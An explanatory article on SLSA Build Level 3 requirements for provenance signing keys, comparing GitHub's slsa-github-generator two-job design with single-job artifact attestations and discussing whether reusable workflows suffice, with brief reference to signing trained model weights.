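# Keeping provenance signing keys away from build steps and training code

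## What SLSA Build Level 3 asks of a signing key

Build provenance is a signed statement of which platform built a piece of software, from which source code and with which settings. Someone who downloads a program can compare the statement with the project's normal way of building and reject the program if the two don't match. How far they can trust this comparison depends on who is able to sign the statement.

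Suppose a project keeps its official source in the repository good/my-package and builds its releases on a shared build service. The service signs provenance with a private key stored in a file that build scripts can read. An attacker copies the repository to evil/my-package, adds a backdoor, and builds the copy on the same service. The attacker's build script compiles the backdoored program and computes its hash. It then writes a provenance document that pairs this hash with the name good/my-package, and signs it with the service's key. A user who checks the download will find a valid signature from the expected service, the right repository, and a matching hash. The user cannot tell from the document that the build script wrote it.

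Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification that grades how well a build resists this kind of tampering. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, and its Build levels run from 0 (no guarantees) to 3, the highest so far. Level 3 rules out the readable key file in the example. SLSA defines an artifact as "an immutable blob of data", which covers trained model weights as well as compiled programs. Training code may run with full administrative privilege on the machines that produce such weights, which raises the question of whether the Level 3 rule can hold there.

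The current version of the specification is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025 as backwards compatible with version 1.1. The banner on SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* page still listed 1.2 as current in late November 2026. According to SLSA's *Current activities* page, a proposed Build Environment track would require build platforms to run on computers that can measure and attest their own state in hardware, though the draft may still change a great deal.

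### The build model and its levels

In SLSA's model, a build runs on a platform that serves many customers, called tenants. Tenants are untrusted users who define the build steps. A tenant starts a build by giving the platform external parameters, usually including a reference to a source repository. The platform's control plane, which an administrator runs out of the tenant's reach, interprets the parameters, fetches an initial set of dependencies, prepares a build environment and starts the tenant's steps inside it. The steps can do anything, including fetching more dependencies, and they produce one or more output artifacts. From Level 2 upward, the control plane then issues provenance describing the whole process.

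In this model, the reference to a git repository is an external parameter, and the source files in the repository are a dependency like any other. If a build runs on many machines, the build environment includes every machine, container and virtual machine that runs steps. A key on one worker of a fifty-machine job is therefore inside the build environment, even if a malicious step runs on a different worker.

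Provenance must identify the output by its cryptographic hash (the subject digest) and name the platform and the external parameters. A verifier, such as a package registry or the end user's installer, checks the signature, checks that the digest matches the file, and compares the parameters with the values it expects for that package. The verifier determines the level from its own configuration, a table that maps each signing identity to the highest level the verifier will credit, so it can count a platform as Level 2 even if the platform claims Level 3.

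Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, and anyone can forge it, but it helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and generates and signs the provenance. The signature exposes later changes to the artifact or the provenance, but not tampering during the build. The platform must have some control that keeps tenants from tampering with provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. The reasoning is that even a weak control will deter an employee who could lose a job for bypassing it. According to SLSA's *Build* page, forging provenance at Level 2 takes an explicit attack that "may be easy to perform", while at Level 3 it takes exploiting a vulnerability beyond the capabilities of most adversaries.

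At Level 3, the signature MUST come from a private key that only the provenance-generating component can access. Level 2 uses SHOULD instead, which in technical standards allows justified exceptions.

### The wording of "Unforgeable"

Level 3 adds a requirement under the name "Provenance is Unforgeable", which has three clauses on accuracy.

One requirement is that the platform keep "any secret material used for authenticating the provenance" in a secure management system suited to such material, accessible only to "the build service account". The signing key is given as an example, but the plain wording also covers a password that unlocks the key and, arguably, a token that a signing service accepts as proof of who is asking. The text names no product or method, so whoever assesses the platform must judge what qualifies. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, an earlier version of its guidance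 for assessors, suggests checking how the operator stores and rotates the secrets, which parts of the organisation can reach them, what protects them in memory, and whether anyone has rehearsed the plan for a compromise. Its examples include hardware security modules, which are dedicated devices that sign on request without releasing the key. An operator may publish its own answers or go to an outside auditor.

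The secret material also "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps". This applies to the whole environment, regardless of user account, so strict file permissions aren't enough. A key that only root can read still violates the requirement if it is on the machine where the tenant's steps run. Keeping the key outside that environment isn't enough either if the isolation is weak. SLSA gives the example of a platform that correctly generates provenance in its control plane, but whose workers can break out of their containers and reach the signing material. That platform needs stronger isolation to meet Level 3.

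The remaining clause says that the control plane must generate or verify every field in the provenance, and that the tenant's steps must not be able to inject or alter the contents. This would matter even if nobody could access the key. If a control plane guarded its key perfectly but signed any document the build worker sent, the attacker in the opening example would not need to read the key file. The script could write the same false document and submit it for the platform to sign. Under SLSA, the worker reports its output artifacts and has no other influence on the provenance.

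Under exceptions carried over from Level 2, the tenant's steps may supply the names and digests of the outputs, and also fields that the format does not require at Level 2, such as the list of resolved dependencies. Level 2 allows the provenance to omit some external parameters, but Level 3 requires it to list them all. An unrecorded parameter could let a tenant bypass verification. For instance, a tenant might pass a compiler flag that overrides a macro and so changes what the program does, and a verifier can reject an unexpected flag only if the provenance lists it.

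Under a separate Level 3 requirement, "Isolated", the platform must guarantee that no build can access any of the platform's secrets, of which the signing key is only one example. This is broader than the access clause of "Unforgeable", which covers only secrets that authenticate provenance. The extra breadth matters because a build that obtained an administrator's credential for the control plane could change what the control plane writes without accessing the signing key.

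The "Isolated" requirement also protects provenance against attacks that don't involve stealing secrets. Suppose a platform runs every build of a project on one machine under one user account. An attacker starts a malicious build that waits for a benign one and swaps its source files. The control plane then accurately records the benign build's parameters and signs the provenance with an uncompromised key, but the resulting program contains a backdoor. Builds that overlap in time therefore must not influence one another, and no build may leave anything behind for the next or plant false entries in a cache that another build will use. The requirement also restricts services that allow remote influence on a build, but a build may still call a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary.

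### What the adversary wants, and who the adversary is

SLSA's guidance for assessors formally defines the attack these requirements are meant to prevent. Let a build with external parameters *P* produce an artifact with hash *X*, and let a build with different parameters *P′* produce an artifact with hash *Y*. The adversary wants a provenance statement, written (*P*, *Y*), indicating that a build with parameters *P* produced the artifact with hash *Y*. The true statements are (*P*, *X*) and (*P′*, *Y*), and the verifier accepts only statements whose parameters are *P*. In the opening example, *P* names good/my-package, *P′* names evil/my-package, and *Y* is the hash of the backdoored program.

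The adversary can get (*P*, *Y*) in two ways. They can tamper with a legitimate build so that a run with parameters *P* produces *Y*, as with the swapped source files. Or they can run an illegitimate build and tamper with its provenance, as the script with the key did. SLSA does not require builds to be reproducible, and many are not, so verifiers usually cannot catch either attack by recomputing *X* and have only the signed statement to tie the hash to the parameters.

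SLSA sorts adversaries by what they can already do.

| Adversary | Powers |
|---|---|
| Project contributor | Start builds, choose those builds' external parameters, modify their environments and run arbitrary code inside them; read and fork the target's source repository and build from the fork |
| Project maintainer | All of the above; start builds under the target project's identity, change its source repository and build from it, change the target build's configuration |
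| Build platform administrator | All of the above; run arbitrary code on the platform, read and modify network traffic, access the control plane's cryptographic secrets, log in to build environments remotely |

The attacker with the forked repository needs only a contributor's powers, which roughly anyone with an account has on an open platform. Level 3 should stop a maintainer from forging provenance, but a maintainer who commits a backdoor to the official repository and builds from it gets accurate provenance. The commit is recorded, and anyone can inspect it. Preventing such a commit is a job for code review, which SLSA covers in a separate Source track.

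Level 3 does not protect against the build platform's administrators. They can reach the signing key by definition, and SLSA explicitly excludes compromise of the platform itself, for example by a malicious insider. An on-call engineer who can log in to build machines to debug them can also alter a build in progress. SLSA leaves this risk with verifiers, who should accept a platform's provenance only if they trust its internal controls, such as two-person approval and audit logs. Because Level 3 covers only tenants, consumers have to trust the few people who run the platform instead of the many who can start a build.

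### Root inside the build environment

The table lists contributors as able to run arbitrary code in a build environment, and the guidance for assessors adds that "Tenants are free to modify the build environment arbitrarily." The threat model therefore includes tenants with root, meaning full administrative privilege in an operating system. A platform can give tenants root in their own build environment without breaking the Level 3 rule, and withholding root is not enough to satisfy it.

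Where the signer can run depends on how far the tenant's root access reaches. Root in a container controls that container and anything an escape from it would expose. If the tenant has root in a virtual machine, the hypervisor separates the tenant from the rest of the platform. Root on the physical host reaches everything on that host, so the signer would have to run on another machine or behind a hardware boundary that the host's administrator cannot cross. The same rule applies in each case, but it becomes harder to follow as the tenant's privilege gets closer to the physical hardware.

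### Why the tenant may supply the digest

SLSA's rule against forgery lets the untrusted party fill in the hash of the output, the one field that identifies the file the statement is about. This looks odd at first, but SLSA lists "forge output digest" among the threats and gives no mitigation for it, on the ground that it is not a problem.

The argument runs as follows. Suppose a malicious build from evil/my-package reports the digest of the genuine release, a file it never produced. The control plane fills in the parameters itself, so the result is (*P′*, *X*). A verifier that expects good/my-package rejects the statement because the repository is wrong, and the false digest makes no difference. Besides, the build could have made the statement true with very little effort, by downloading the genuine release and copying it unchanged from input to output. A lie that buys the adversary nothing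 beyond what an honest copy would have bought is not worth defending against. (A footnote adds a technical qualification. The adversary must have the artifact, and not merely its hash, in order to copy it. SLSA knows of no case where this causes trouble.)

The adversary needs the pair (*P*, *Y*), and controlling the digest field alone is not enough to produce it. Someone must either change the first member of the pair, which the control plane writes, or get foreign steps into a run with parameters *P*, which isolation prevents.

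The reasoning holds, but it limits what the provenance can show. Suppose the steps belonging to *P* are themselves dishonest, perhaps because one of the project's dependencies is malicious, and they compile *X* but report *Y*. By the same argument this is not a forgery, since those steps could have fetched *Y* from somewhere and copied it to the output. Level 3 provenance ties an artifact to a run and its parameters, but it is not evidence that the run produced the artifact by the method its source code describes.

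### Stealing a key and using it

The entry "Steal cryptographic secrets" on SLSA's list of threats covers more than theft. It describes an adversary who would "use or exfiltrate" the provenance signing key. Exfiltrating a key means taking a copy of it, and a hardware security module is a good defence against that. Using a key requires much less, only the ability to get a signature on a document of one's choice, which may be called signing authority.

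In 2012, attackers compromised one of Adobe's machines, moved from there to a build server, and obtained valid Adobe signatures on malicious utilities. Adobe confirmed in a statement, which appears in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, that nobody had extracted the private key from its hardware module. The build server's only right over the key infrastructure was to send requests to the code signing service. This was enough for the attackers to request signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", as Adobe's Brad Arkin put it in remarks reported by SiliconANGLE (2012). The signatures were on programs rather than provenance, but provenance signing has the same weakness, because a module that signs what an authorised machine sends it will sign false provenance once an attacker controls that machine.

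The hardware did limit how long the damage could last. An attacker with a copy of the key could have gone on signing from anywhere, whereas one who depends on the signing service can no longer sign once the operator cuts off the server. Cutting off the server does not make the provenance already signed any more accurate.

One could argue that the access clause of "Unforgeable" permits Adobe's arrangement, because a key behind a request interface is not "accessible" to a build environment that never sees it. In October 2023 a SLSA contributor opened an issue asking for clarification of this requirement at Level 3. However "accessible" is read, the clause about fields rules out letting a tenant have an entire provenance document signed, because the tenant can then inject its contents, wherever the key is. If the tenant can send only an output digest and the control plane fills in the rest from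 its own records, the tenant has no signing authority that matters, for the same reasons that a forged digest is harmless.

Mark Mishaev's practitioner talk, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, offers a working test. A platform is not at Level 3 if an attacker who fully compromises a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. "Trusted" here has to mean "trusted and false", because even on a sound platform a compromised job will normally end with a trusted attestation that truthfully names the job's parameters and whatever file came out. Mishaev, an engineering director at the code-hosting company GitLab, describes a design that passes the test in this sense. GitLab's backend waits until the job has ended, assembles the provenance from its own records of the source, the commit and the machine that ran the job, and obtains the signature with a credential that the job never sees. Mishaev advises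 teams to move signing out of the job before they work on cutting builds off from the network, since otherwise they "harden the wrong boundary".

Many platforms let customers attach their own build machines, called self-hosted runners, which makes it less clear where the control plane ends and the tenant begins. SLSA assigns the Level 3 requirements based on which systems inform the provenance. If the platform generates the provenance and only calls the runner to carry out individual tasks, the requirements apply to the platform alone. If the runner generates the provenance itself, it has to meet all of them. If the platform gives the runner a credential for generating provenance, the requirements apply to both, so the customer's machine must meet the same standard of key storage and isolation as the platform.

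## Signing on a separate machine with GitHub's reusable workflows

GitHub Actions is GitHub's build service. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file in the repository that lists one or more jobs, and GitHub runs each job on a machine called a runner. Many open-source projects write, review and release their software entirely on GitHub and do not want to pay for a second build service. For them, engineers at Google and other SLSA contributors wrote slsa-github-generator, a set of ready-made workflows that produce Level 3 provenance. Google described the method in April 2022, with a prototype for Go programs.

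The developers hold that building and signing should happen on different machines, and that a project's own maintainers must have no access to the signing machine. *Technical Design*, their design document, assumes that maintainers may be malicious, which corresponds to the "project maintainer" on SLSA's list of adversaries. A backdoor that a maintainer commits openly is out of scope, as it is for SLSA Level 3 in general.

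Suppose the maintainer of good/my-package wants to release a backdoored program with provenance that names a clean commit. The backdoor must never appear in the public repository, so the maintainer needs a false provenance statement with a valid signature.

### Why an ordinary workflow fails

A signing key is not safe among the repository's encrypted secrets, although storing it there and signing in the last step of the release workflow would be the simplest arrangement. Every maintainer with push access can get those secrets, whatever rules protect the main branch, so the malicious maintainer could take the key and sign anything.

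Removing the stored key is not enough, because the maintainer also writes the workflow file. Even if a program that writes accurate provenance runs in its own job, the maintainer could use the workflow to interfere with it without changing its source code. The workflow can set environment variables for that job, and on Linux an environment variable can make most programs load an extra library at startup, which could change what the provenance program writes. The workflow can also add a step that replaces the program before it runs, attach services (helper containers that run beside the job), or set defaults such as the shell that interprets the job's commands.

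A reusable workflow, which other workflows can call only through the inputs it declares, closes these routes. The calling job contains a reference to the reusable workflow, values for its inputs and a grant of permissions. GitHub does not allow the calling job to add steps or environment variables, and it does not pass on environment variables set elsewhere in the caller's file. The maintainer can therefore choose the input values but can't edit the job that the reusable workflow runs.

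The inputs could still carry an attack. If a workflow pastes an input into a shell command, a maintainer can supply text that the shell will run as a second command. The Go builder therefore accepts only environment variables whose names begin with GO or CGO_ and compiler options on a permitted list, and it starts the compiler with a direct system call instead of through a shell. SLSA's workflow for container images puts the caller's values into variables with names like UNTRUSTED_IMAGE, which the script handles as data. The first separation therefore depends on the code that reads the inputs, but that code is the same for every project, so reviewers need to check it only once.

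### Why the build also needs its own machine

A reusable workflow keeps out the maintainer's workflow file, but compiling a project usually still means running scripts that the project supplies. If the trusted workflow compiled and signed in a single job, a build script with enough privilege could read the signing key from memory or replace the signing program.

The trusted workflow therefore builds in one job and writes and signs the provenance in another. GitHub starts every job in a fresh virtual machine, and the developers rely on this to isolate signing from the build. Even a build script with root access finds no signing key in its virtual machine. *Technical Design* mentions removing administrative privilege only as an optional measure for builds that must stay off the network.

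The build and signing jobs need separate permissions as well as separate machines. A job proves its origin with an identity token that names the workflow, and the verifier checks that name but not which job requested the token. A build job that could request a token would therefore get a credential as good as the signing job's, and could sign provenance without access to the signing machine.

The SLSA project's delegator workflow belongs to the *Build Your Own Builder (BYOB) Framework*, which lets the author of an existing GitHub build tool hand over orchestration and signing to trusted workflows. In the source code for version 1.10.0, the delegator workflow starts with no permissions. It then gives the build job permission to write releases and packages, and gives the provenance job permission only to request an identity token. An early version of the container-based builder by GOSST, Google's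 Open Source Security Team, also lets a preliminary job request a token to find the name and version of the workflow it is running in. That job runs only the SLSA project's own code.

### One release, step by step

The following trace follows good/my-package through a release with a builder of this kind. Details differ a little between the builders.

1. Someone starts a release, for example by pushing a version tag, and the project's workflow calls the trusted one. The maintainer controls a great deal here: the commit, the trigger, the input values, the version of the trusted workflow, and any other jobs that run alongside it. The maintainer must also permit the called workflow to request identity tokens. Refusing only means that nobody signs.

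2. A separate job, which runs none of the project's code, writes the part of the provenance that describes the build. In the container-based builder this job does a dry run, which records the source repository, the commit and the container image with its hash. A comment in the source explains that the values are trustworthy because the job does not invoke the compiler. The maintainer chose some of these values in the first step but has no influence on how the job records them.

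3. The build job fetches the source and runs the build. The maintainer's code controls everything inside this virtual machine, including the output file and the hash that the job reports for it.

4. The build job passes its results on. GitHub offers two channels between jobs. Artifact storage takes large files, but every job in the workflow can upload to it, so a job that the maintainer added could overwrite what the build left there. Job outputs hold only small values, and GitHub files each one under the name of the job that produced it. The developers send the file through storage and its SHA-256 hash through the job output, and the receiving job recomputes the hash. In the delegator, the file in question is a short list of output names and digests, so the signing job never has to handle the program itself. The maintainer can spoil the stored file, in which case the run stops, but can't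 change another job's output.

5. GitHub gives the signing job a credential that the job exchanges for an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which states the calling repository, the commit, the trigger, and the path and version of the reusable workflow. The maintainer can get identity tokens too, from a job in the project's own workflow. GitHub fills in the workflow field, however, and those tokens name the maintainer's file.

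6. The signing program generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key with the token to Fulcio, the certificate authority of the open-source signing project Sigstore. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the trusted workflow for ten minutes. The private key never leaves the program or appears in a log. The maintainer controls nothing on this machine.

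7. The program signs the provenance and records the signing in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. The log's timestamp later allows a verifier to confirm that the signature falls within the ten minutes. An entry also makes the repository's name public, so for private repositories the workflow stops unless the maintainers have agreed to this. The maintainer may suppress the finished provenance, and a consumer who insists on provenance will then reject the release.

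8. The verifier obtains the certificate, either by searching Rekor for the artifact's hash or from a bundle that travels with the download. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to Fulcio's root and that the signature is valid, and then reads the workflow's name from the certificate and compares it with the builder it trusts. It goes on to check the file against the subject digest and the repository and commit against its expectations. The maintainer controls the download page and can put any file and any document on it.

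The maintainer's plan must still get past the last step. Provenance signed in the maintainer's own workflow carries the wrong workflow name. Calling the trusted workflow from a private fork puts the fork's name in the certificate, and building a secret branch puts the secret commit there. A program swapped in after signing doesn't match the signed digest. The early container-based builder uploads finished programs to the release page without checking them against their hashes, a gap its programmers marked for later work. An attacker who exploited that gap would leave a file that does not match its provenance.

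All of this depends on the verifier checking that the certificate names the trusted workflow. Fulcio will certify a temporary key for the maintainer's workflow as well as for the trusted one, so a valid signature and certificate chain show only that some workflow signed the provenance.

The same comparison also makes the approach practical, because a program may have hundreds of dependencies and nobody can inspect the release workflow of each. In SLSA's *Comparison to new GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a 2024 discussion, contributors argue that the level must therefore belong to the builder and hold for every project that uses it. One of them was answering a user who hoped to claim Level 3 with GitHub's built-in attestations because their own workflow had no risky inputs. GitHub accepts part of this argument. Its *Artifact attestations* rates the built-in feature alone as Level 2 and says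 that building in a reusable workflow can raise it to Level 3.

### Builders and generators

The project offers two kinds of workflow. A builder runs the build inside the trusted workflow, as in the trace above. A generator leaves the build in the maintainer's own job and receives only the names and hashes of the outputs. The generic generator takes a list of hashes, and the one for container images takes an image name and a digest. Both kinds of workflow sign inside the trusted workflow on a separate machine, using the same sequence of token, certificate and log entry.

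Generators are much easier to adopt, because a project can keep its existing build and add one job after it. The maintainer's job can send the generator any hash, but by SLSA's argument about forged digests this does no harm, because the provenance will still name the maintainer's repository, commit and workflow file.

The generator's provenance proves only that a run of a certain workflow file, at a certain commit, supplied a certain hash. According to SLSA, this file may do anything from copying in a ready-made program from elsewhere to running a huge build script, so verifiers need to audit it before they can trust the build. The malicious maintainer of good/my-package could write a release workflow that downloads the backdoored program and reports its hash. The resulting provenance would be true, but it could fool a user who checks only the repository name and the source code. Anyone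 who opened the workflow file could see the download.

A maintainer could remove even that evidence by using an input that the provenance doesn't record. In the 2024 discussion, one contributor pointed out that the maintainer could hide the code that builds an artifact by passing it in as such an input, which the workflow would then paste into a shell command. This is why Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters. The generators record the inputs of a manually started run, and the project later made them record the repository's configuration variables as well.

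A builder's provenance supports a stronger conclusion because the trusted workflow itself starts the build, in a fresh virtual machine, and can record the command it ran. With the container-based builder, the provenance includes the container image and the command, such as "cargo build --release", the standard command for compiling a Rust program. A verifier can compare both with what the project normally uses, without reading a workflow file. The maintainer of good/my-package could no longer hide a download in the release workflow and would have to put it in the source code or a dependency, which Level 3 does not prevent.

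The project labels both kinds "Level 3" in its file names, but Level 3 also requires isolation between builds, and a generator cannot directly observe the machine where the maintainer's job ran. In a January 2024 request in SLSA's *Issues*, a contributor asked the developers of the project's verification tool to distinguish the builder from the signer for generators. The distinction seems right because, with a generator, the identity in the certificate belongs to the signer, and a verifier who treats it as the builder's identity is making an assumption about the build machine.

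### What the user has to trust

Users no longer have to trust the maintainer to tell the truth about a build. They have to trust others instead, and *Technical Design* lists them.

| Trusted party | What users rely on it to do | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Run exactly the code in the workflow, keep jobs and callers apart, carry job outputs unaltered, issue truthful identity tokens | A build script reaches the signing machine, or an attacker gets a token in the trusted workflow's name |
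| Sigstore | Check the identity token before certifying a key | An attacker's key gets a certificate that names the trusted workflow |
| The trusted workflow and the verification tool | Isolate the build, write correct provenance, check signatures properly | A genuine signature covers false fields, or a verifier accepts a bad one |

This design depends mostly on trusting GitHub. That adds little risk for a project that already keeps its source, reviews and releases there, because GitHub could already tamper with any of them. Level 3 does not cover attacks by the platform's administrators in any case.

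The workflow's code is a more interesting dependency because a small group maintains it and many projects share it. According to SLSA's introduction to the repository, callers must refer to the workflow by a full version tag such as v2.1.0. For third-party code, GitHub instead recommends a reference by hash, which permanently fixes the content. Someone with enough rights over the repository can move a tag to different code. The developers chose to require tags because of limits in GitHub Actions, but as a result, a user who trusts the name in the certificate is also trusting whoever controls the project's tags.

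Few people now seem to be working on the code. On 21 April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation's automated Scorecard tool found one commit and six instances of activity on issues in the previous 90 days (OpenSSF, 2026). The newest release was version 2.1.0, which was out by 27 February 2025, when an update bot proposed it to another project in *chore(deps): update slsa-framework/slsa-github-generator action to v2.1.0* (2025). The developers have not abandoned the project, though. API Evangelist's *SLSA GitHub Generator*, a directory entry based on GitHub's data, dates the latest commit to 7 August 2026.

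Scorecard gave the repository 7 out of 10 overall, with full marks for code review, and flagged 95 known vulnerabilities. It finds these by matching published warnings against the software a repository contains or depends on, and does not test whether an attacker could use any of them against the signing job. Scorecard also found that only 17 of 66 references to third-party actions, the reusable steps from which workflows are made, were fixed by hash. This is probably less serious than it looks, because most of the other references seem to be calls to the project's own actions by version tag. In the delegator workflow, Scorecard flagged 12 references, and version 1.10.0 of that file contains exactly 12 such calls, while its calls to an outside action use a hash. A more serious finding is that the rules protecting the main branch do not bind the repository's administrators, who could therefore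 change the code there without review.

None of this breaks the design, but a verifier adopting slsa-github-generator today relies on old releases of shared code that gets little maintenance, and should have a plan for a flaw in the signing job.

### Why a self-hosted runner voids the guarantee

The argument holds only if the signing job runs on GitHub's machines. A customer who attaches a self-hosted runner has full control of the host. If the maintainer of good/my-package owned the machine that ran the signing job, GitHub would send it the job and the credential for requesting an identity token. The maintainer could ignore the trusted workflow's code, take the credential, and exchange it for a token that names the trusted workflow. Fulcio would issue a certificate based on that token, and the maintainer could then sign a statement pairing the clean commit with the backdoored program's hash.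 The statement would pass the verifier's checks of the workflow name, repository, commit and digest.

The developers accept that, on a self-hosted runner, a verifier has no guarantee that the intended workflow ran at all unless the verifier also trusts the runner's owner. The delegator's source code specifies a standard GitHub machine for each of its jobs, and the caller has no input to change this. Lewis, a project maintainer, printed the contents of a Sigstore certificate from a GitHub workflow, and one of its fields has the value "github-hosted". As a further check, a verifier can require that value.

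With a generator, this check covers only the signing job, because the token describes the job that requested it. The build itself may have run on the maintainer's own hardware. The provenance would still name the right repository and workflow file, so this isn't forgery in SLSA's sense, but outsiders couldn't tell whether an earlier build had left something behind on the machine or another build had interfered. SLSA's *Pull requests* includes a February 2024 change to ensure that generic generators don't use self-hosted runners, which was still a draft that May.

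An organisation could train on its own accelerator nodes, connected to GitHub as self-hosted runners, and leave the signing to a generator on GitHub's machines. This would keep the key away from the training code, but the signed statement would contain a hash reported by a machine that only the organisation controls.

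## Signing in the same job with short-lived certificates

To sign on a separate machine, a project has to split its release workflow into jobs and pass files and hashes between them. GitHub's provenance feature, artifact attestations, is much easier to adopt. The maintainer gives the existing build job permission to request an identity token and adds a final step that runs actions/attest-build-provenance on the finished file. (A more general action, actions/attest, also signs other statements, such as a list of a program's components.) The maintainer has no keys to manage, and users can verify a download with one command, as GitHub's *Artifact Attestations public beta* (2024) advertised.

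Like slsa-github-generator, the added step exchanges an identity token for a short-lived certificate, but it does so on the machine that built the file. According to GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), the signing process discards the private key immediately after use. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, list some of the questions that a long-lived key raises: whether to keep it in a hardware module or a file, how to tell if it has leaked, and how users find out which key to check. GitHub also regards revocation lists, the usual remedy for a stolen key, as "too problematic to use effectively", but a certificate that expires within minutes hardly needs revoking.

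The case for this design is largely that more projects will adopt it. In *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* (Engineer in Tokyo), Ian Lewis, who has worked on slsa-github-generator, concedes that the separate-job design is harder to use, and that ease of use improves security because more projects will sign. Many projects could benefit, since public and open-source projects used 11.5 billion minutes of GitHub Actions in 2025, 35% more than the year before, according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, also accepts provenance that a project signs with a token from its publishing job, so projects can use this design without adding GitHub's step themselves.

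GitHub rates its feature Level 2, the same level SLSA (2026) gives npm's built-in provenance. The feature falls short of Level 3 because its signing step runs in the same virtual machine as the project's build steps, so those steps may be able to reach the temporary key. Level 3 forbids that, however briefly the key exists.

### The "Level 2+" argument

Some people call the combination of Level 2 and Sigstore "Level 2+", though the specification does not use that name. They argue that someone who steals the temporary key still cannot lie about the most important facts, because the key comes with a certificate that the thief did not write.

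Suppose the attacker from the opening example builds the backdoored copy, evil/my-package, with GitHub's attestation step and takes over the temporary key. The attacker can now write and sign any provenance document.

| Field | Provenance body, written by the attacker | Certificate, issued by Fulcio |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | good/my-package | evil/my-package |
| Commit | The clean commit | The commit with the backdoor |
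| Workflow | The release workflow of good/my-package | The workflow in evil/my-package |
| Subject digest | The backdoored program | Not recorded |

The signature is valid, and a verifier who reads only the provenance body will accept the file, but one who reads the certificate will see the wrong repository and reject it. The certificate's fields come from GitHub's identity token, so code in the job could not change them. GitHub's verification command compares the certificate with the user's expected owner or repository. Lewis points out that the command does not need the provenance body.

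In SLSA's terms, the certificate works as a small provenance document written by the control plane. The job supplies only the digest, which SLSA already lets tenants do. The certificate therefore defeats the forgery in the opening example even though the attacker holds the key.

The result is weaker when the malicious code gets into a release of good/my-package itself, for instance through a dependency. The certificate then names the correct repository, commit and workflow, and the malicious code can sign any file under those names, including one that the build never produced. The verifier still learns that the certificate came from a job in that workflow at that commit, but learns nothing reliable about how the job made the file.

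How much the verifier learns also depends on which fields they compare. The command requires only an owner or a repository, so a user who gives just the owner will accept a certificate from any of that owner's repositories. GitHub notes that users can also enforce rules on the other fields, for example by requiring a protected branch.

### Where the certificate stops helping

One of three limits Lewis lists for this arrangement is that an attacker can copy the temporary key to another machine and use it there until the certificate expires, which leaves less evidence than signing inside the job. The attacker could then offer the signed malicious package on a mirror site. Each certificate lasts ten minutes, but code in the job can request another identity token, and with it another certificate, for as long as the job runs. For a compiler this may mean a few more minutes, but if a training run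 lasted three weeks and its job held the same permission, the training code could sign for three weeks.

A project can check the transparency log for signatures it did not expect, which gives some protection here. Private repositories lack this protection because GitHub signs their attestations through its own Sigstore instance, which keeps no transparency log.

Another limit is that code in the job can alter any provenance recorded outside the certificate. Suppose a maintainer starts a release by hand and enters a compiler option that switches off a security check. The certificate records that someone started the run manually, but not the option. The provenance body could record the option, but code in the job could change the body before signing. Lewis says an attacker can't use such inputs to attack the provenance but can use them to attack the build without leaving a trace, which makes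 an incident harder to investigate. Level 3 closes this gap by requiring the provenance to list every external parameter.

The remaining limit is the dependence on Fulcio. The "Level 2+" argument holds only if the certificate authority can interpret GitHub's tokens and copies their contents into the certificate, so a company that must use its own certificate authority can't simply substitute it. Lewis doesn't think this matters much for open-source projects, and slsa-github-generator also uses Fulcio. But with separate signing, the provenance body is trustworthy by itself because the tenant's code has no access to the signer. A company could therefore have another authority certify that signer and would lose less by doing so.

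### Whether a reusable workflow is enough for Level 3

GitHub's documentation does not make clear what a reusable workflow has to separate from what in order to reach Level 3.

The overview page says that reusable workflows can provide "isolation between the build process and the calling workflow". GitHub's accompanying guide tells maintainers to "take your build steps and move them into a reusable workflow", and says this workflow "must also generate artifact attestations". Its code samples show the permissions the two workflows need and the verification commands. They do not define any jobs, and the guide does not tell readers to build in one job and sign in another.

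A maintainer can therefore follow the guide and still put everything in one job, as Attested Delivery's *SLSA Build Level 3 Is Nearly Free* does in its example. That job checks out the project's source, builds a container image, uploads it and signs the provenance, and it has permission to request identity tokens throughout. The article concludes that the caller cannot reach the token or influence the provenance, and calls the result Level 3.

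The conclusion holds for the caller's workflow file but not for the caller's source code. The job builds the image by running the commands in the project's Dockerfile, which the project's maintainers write. Those commands run in a container, which puts a barrier between them and the token, but the container is on the same virtual machine as the signing step. A project that builds with ordinary scripts wouldn't have that barrier, because GitHub grants the token permission to the whole job, and a script started by any step can use it just as the signing step can.

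Such a token would name the vetted reusable workflow, so a verifier who requires that workflow would accept the signature. The repository and commit in the certificate would still be accurate, so this is "Level 2+" again, except that the certificate names a more reputable workflow. The verifier could not be sure that the vetted instructions had produced the file, and providing that assurance is the reason for vetting them.

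A GitHub blog post on reaching Level 3 describes a different design, in which signing takes place on separate hardware from the build. It says the key distinction is the "separation of the signature process from the rest of your build job". Its sample workflow has one job, which only signs, using a file name and digest from the caller. (The sample declares one input and then uses two others, so it is better read as a sketch.) The build scripts can't reach the token, but the build itself stays in the maintainer's own workflow, as it does with slsa-github-generator's generators. Checking the name of the signing workflow therefore covers only the signing, although the post says it ensures that the expected pipeline both built and signed the file.

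The disagreement is over what counts as a "user-defined build step". GitHub takes the term to mean the instructions in a workflow file. On this reading, instructions that an organisation has vetted and the caller can't change belong to the platform, so they may run in the same job as the signer. GitHub takes this view when it equates Level 3 with building in a reusable workflow whose instructions the organisation has vetted. SLSA partly supports this view by describing a shared reusable workflow as GitHub's current path to Level 3, without mentioning separate jobs.

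Under the stricter reading, which Lewis applies to GitHub's action, the build steps include any code they run, such as the project's scripts and dependencies, so the signer must be on a different machine from all of that code. This fits the specification better, because the Level 3 rule keeps secrets out of the environment that runs the steps, regardless of who wrote the workflow file. According to SLSA's 2026 article, Level 3 builders sign "with keys the build cannot reach". GitHub's reading holds only if the vetted workflow runs no project code, for example if it only packs data files into an archive.

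A project can satisfy both readings by using slsa-github-generator's two-job design inside its reusable workflow. GitHub's guide allows this but doesn't ask for it.

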